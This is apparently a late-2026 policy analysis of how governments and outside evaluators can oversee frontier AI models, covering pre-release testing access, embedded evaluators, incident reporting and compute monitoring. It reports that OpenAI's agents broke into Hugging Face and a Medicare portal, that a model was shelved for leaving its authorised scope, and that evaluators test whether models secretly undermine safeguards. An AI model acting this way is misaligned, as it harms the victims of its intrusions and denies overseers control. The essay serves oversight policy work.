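In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI did not get access to the next version of Mythos.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for selected American organisations. American testers had examined the model, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States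 had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

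It is unclear when the White House first made the request. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government on wider access, so officials were probably involved by 1 September. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not always exclude Britain, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The US government had a plausible reason to want access before AISI. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and because AISI has links with British intelligence, sharing a model with its testers may also help a foreign government's spies. But Anthropic didn't delay the launch of Mythos 5.1 until AISI had tested it, so the American request for a head start left Britain no chance to find problems before the first customers began using the model.

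The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The dispute had lasted 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

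Developers have since given AISI access in at least two cases. Narayan said in October that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Neither case shows that Anthropic has resumed sharing its strongest models.

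Britain could get the model only if Anthropic offered it and the US government allowed it. The White House only made a request, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously after the June export order. Even with Washington's permission, AISI could not have obtained the model if Anthropic had chosen to withhold it, because AISI has no power to demand models from companies.

Britain is a close American ally with a respected institute, but it still had to lobby for access. Narayan admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" couldn't be sure how long any arrangement would last (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). An international inspectorate would have more members to argue on its behalf. But the United States would have more to fear from giving it access to a model capable of hacking, because the inspectorate would answer to governments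 that the United States trusts less than it trusts Britain.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding the model protected the public from it, but OpenAI still had the weights. A rule that required outside testing only before release would not have applied to GPT-6.1.

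Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model by publishing the model's work. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI chose which of the model's abilities to show. Mathematicians can check the proofs, many of which came in a form that a computer can verify, but they can't test the model on other tasks, such as breaking into a network or planning a biological attack.

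Few laws cover models that developers use internally but have not released. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials learn what the company concluded, but the requirement doesn't give anyone the right to repeat the tests. An international rule could require a developer to give inspectors access when it first uses a model internally, rather than at release, which may never happen.

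### Who learned of two incidents, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't learn until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The public got detailed accounts on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, when OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports.

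If an inspector had asked OpenAI about the breach on 17 July, the company could honestly have said that it knew of no involvement. A reporting duty wouldn't have helped during those first days, because it usually starts when the company learns of an incident. The victim had better information, which is a good reason for an oversight body to take reports from victims as well as developers.

In the second case, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This time OpenAI knew, but Australia learned of it only weeks later, which left its government less time to look for damage or close the security gap.

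No American federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell either victim. The White House task force did not announce its demand for incident reports until October, after both cases, and it later relied on voluntary practices. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, but it defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The report goes to California, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU, though models used only internally may fall outside the AI Act.

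In November California sued OpenAI over its handling of such incidents. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which neither AISI nor a voluntary evaluator can do.

### What embedded evaluators can see

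An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days later. Six staff of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing what they cover. These terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

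OpenAI took 65 days and admitted four organisations on narrower terms.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model designs |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Four months; free to talk only to approved staff |
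| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the largest run of one type of training | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Researchers complained that the OpenAI programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the work, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers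 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes three safety researchers who think the terms make it easy to hide things. The researchers aren't neutral, since OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly for sharing information with outsiders. But they had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, so they know what such an investigation needs.

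Anthropic has therefore delivered most of what it promised, though so far with only one evaluator. OpenAI has delivered a useful pilot, but it gives evaluators far less access than an employee has. Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may still hesitate to embarrass the company. Reuters also reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

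Apollo's method could suit an international inspectorate. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims and let evaluators try to disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. A single clear case in the company's records would refute it. If evaluators find none, the claim is only as reliable as the records, so they also have to check whether the monitoring covered everything. Inspectors using this method would need only the evidence that bears on the claim, not all of a company's secrets.

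Publication rights affect how much outsiders learn from this work. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI declines to vouch for it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". The right would be valuable in any inspection agreement because a foreign government could then tell a clean report from an incomplete one.

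An oversight body could choose and pay evaluators itself, which would make them more independent of developers. It would still need the consent of the developer's home state, even to inspect an office in San Francisco. The US government could probably use the deemed-export rule, which it used in June, to stop a foreign inspector from seeing a model there.

### What the network of institutes adds

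Governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to ABC Color, governments and developers agreed in the Paris Call to draw on the network's work for a common way of evaluating models, particularly for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks and for loss of control.

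Common methods would make results easier to trust. If Japan and Canada ran different tests and got different results, they couldn't tell whether the model or the method explained the gap, but if they ran the same test in the same way, they could look for the reason. Smaller institutes could also divide the work, since few of them can afford to build something like Zero Energy alone. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share good practice and research findings, according to the AI Security Institute.

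But the network can freely test only open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which it used in its first joint exercise. For closed models, it depends on the access its members have negotiated. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, all the other members simultaneously lost the chance to test it, so having nine institutes gave no more protection against an American refusal than having one. China isn't a member, which limits what the network can learn about unreleased Chinese models.

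The network could help most by passing on findings. An institute that has tested a model can tell other governments which systems need repair, without sharing the model itself. Developers and the home state would need to agree to this in advance, because an institute that shared secrets without permission might lose its access.

### Incident registries and reports from suppliers

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are public registries of AI incidents, compiled mainly from press coverage. They are good for studying patterns but can't warn a government about an incident before journalists find out. A useful official registry would need confidential reports from developers and victims, and a duty to alert any country whose systems might be affected.

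International rules on nuclear accidents provide a precedent. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet Union had announced it. Within six months, a convention was in force requiring states to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any other state that an accident may affect. Governments could negotiate a similar duty for AI without agreeing on inspections or limits on training. Under such a rule, the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare access as soon as it knew. The United States would also need a domestic law requiring OpenAI to report the incident quickly, because the duty to warn would apply only once the government knew.

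Cloud companies could report large training runs without seeing a developer's code. A provider that rents 50,000 H100s to one developer for ten weeks knows that the chips could have carried out at most about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, running at peak speed throughout. It could therefore report that a run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was possible. Steady use day and night would suggest training, because demand from a developer's own customers tends to rise and fall with the working day.

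This method has two gaps. If a developer divided the run equally among four providers, each would calculate an upper limit of about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run would go unreported unless a central office added up their records. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips owned by their own corporate groups, so no outside provider could report on most of their work.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal was still not binding when President Trump took office a year later. An international version would have to cover domestic customers too, since most leading developers are American companies that rent or own chips in the United States.

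Chip suppliers know little about how customers use their products, but their delivery records would show where large clusters might be. An inspectorate could compare these records with the list of declared data centres and ask about any discrepancies. The records wouldn't show where smuggled chips ended up, and they wouldn't reveal a small group running a downloaded model on a few machines.

### Whether the UN should examine models where companies make them

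The UN has produced a great deal of work on AI, but its staff don't examine unreleased models. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues that the UN works only on the "demand side", meaning AI's effects on society, and has no meaningful presence on the "supply side", where companies build, test and release models. He asks why the assurance that American and British testers provide to their governments shouldn't be available to the other 191 UN members.

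He proposes that the UN set up a small permanent evaluation unit from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, and then invite developers to extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to cover it. Developers might accept because one widely trusted evaluation could spare them separate demands from many countries.

Accascina's description is largely right, but he wrote before the British dispute, which exposed the main weakness in his plan. A UN unit with voluntary agreements would need the same two consents as AISI and would probably find the American one harder to get. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union also seemed unlikely to accept nuclear inspection in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. They did create the agency, but it never gained the right to inspect their weapons programmes.

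A UN unit could still start with work that needs no such consent. It could test open-weight models, which the White House's testing framework leaves out, and publish the results in several languages. It could also help countries without an institute to interpret findings from abroad. This work would build up skilled staff before any government allowed them inside a laboratory.

The table sets out what an outside overseer could see and stop under the arrangements in place in December 2026.

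| Holder | What an overseer can see | What anyone can stop | Whose consent access needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Released models, through ordinary customer access; unreleased models, training and incidents only as far as the company allows | The home state can cut off access to a model; chip and cloud suppliers can withhold computing power | The developer and its home state |
| State programme | Large data centres, chip purchases and the movement of researchers, but little about the model | Other states can restrict chips and equipment | That state |
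| Open-weight developer | Everything in the published weights; little about the next model | The home state can block a future release, but nobody can recall existing copies | Nobody for published models; the developer and its home state for unreleased ones |
| Individual | Use of rented chips, if the provider monitors it; almost nothing on a home computer | A provider can close an account; police can seize equipment if they find it | The cloud provider for its records; the owner or a court for a private machine |
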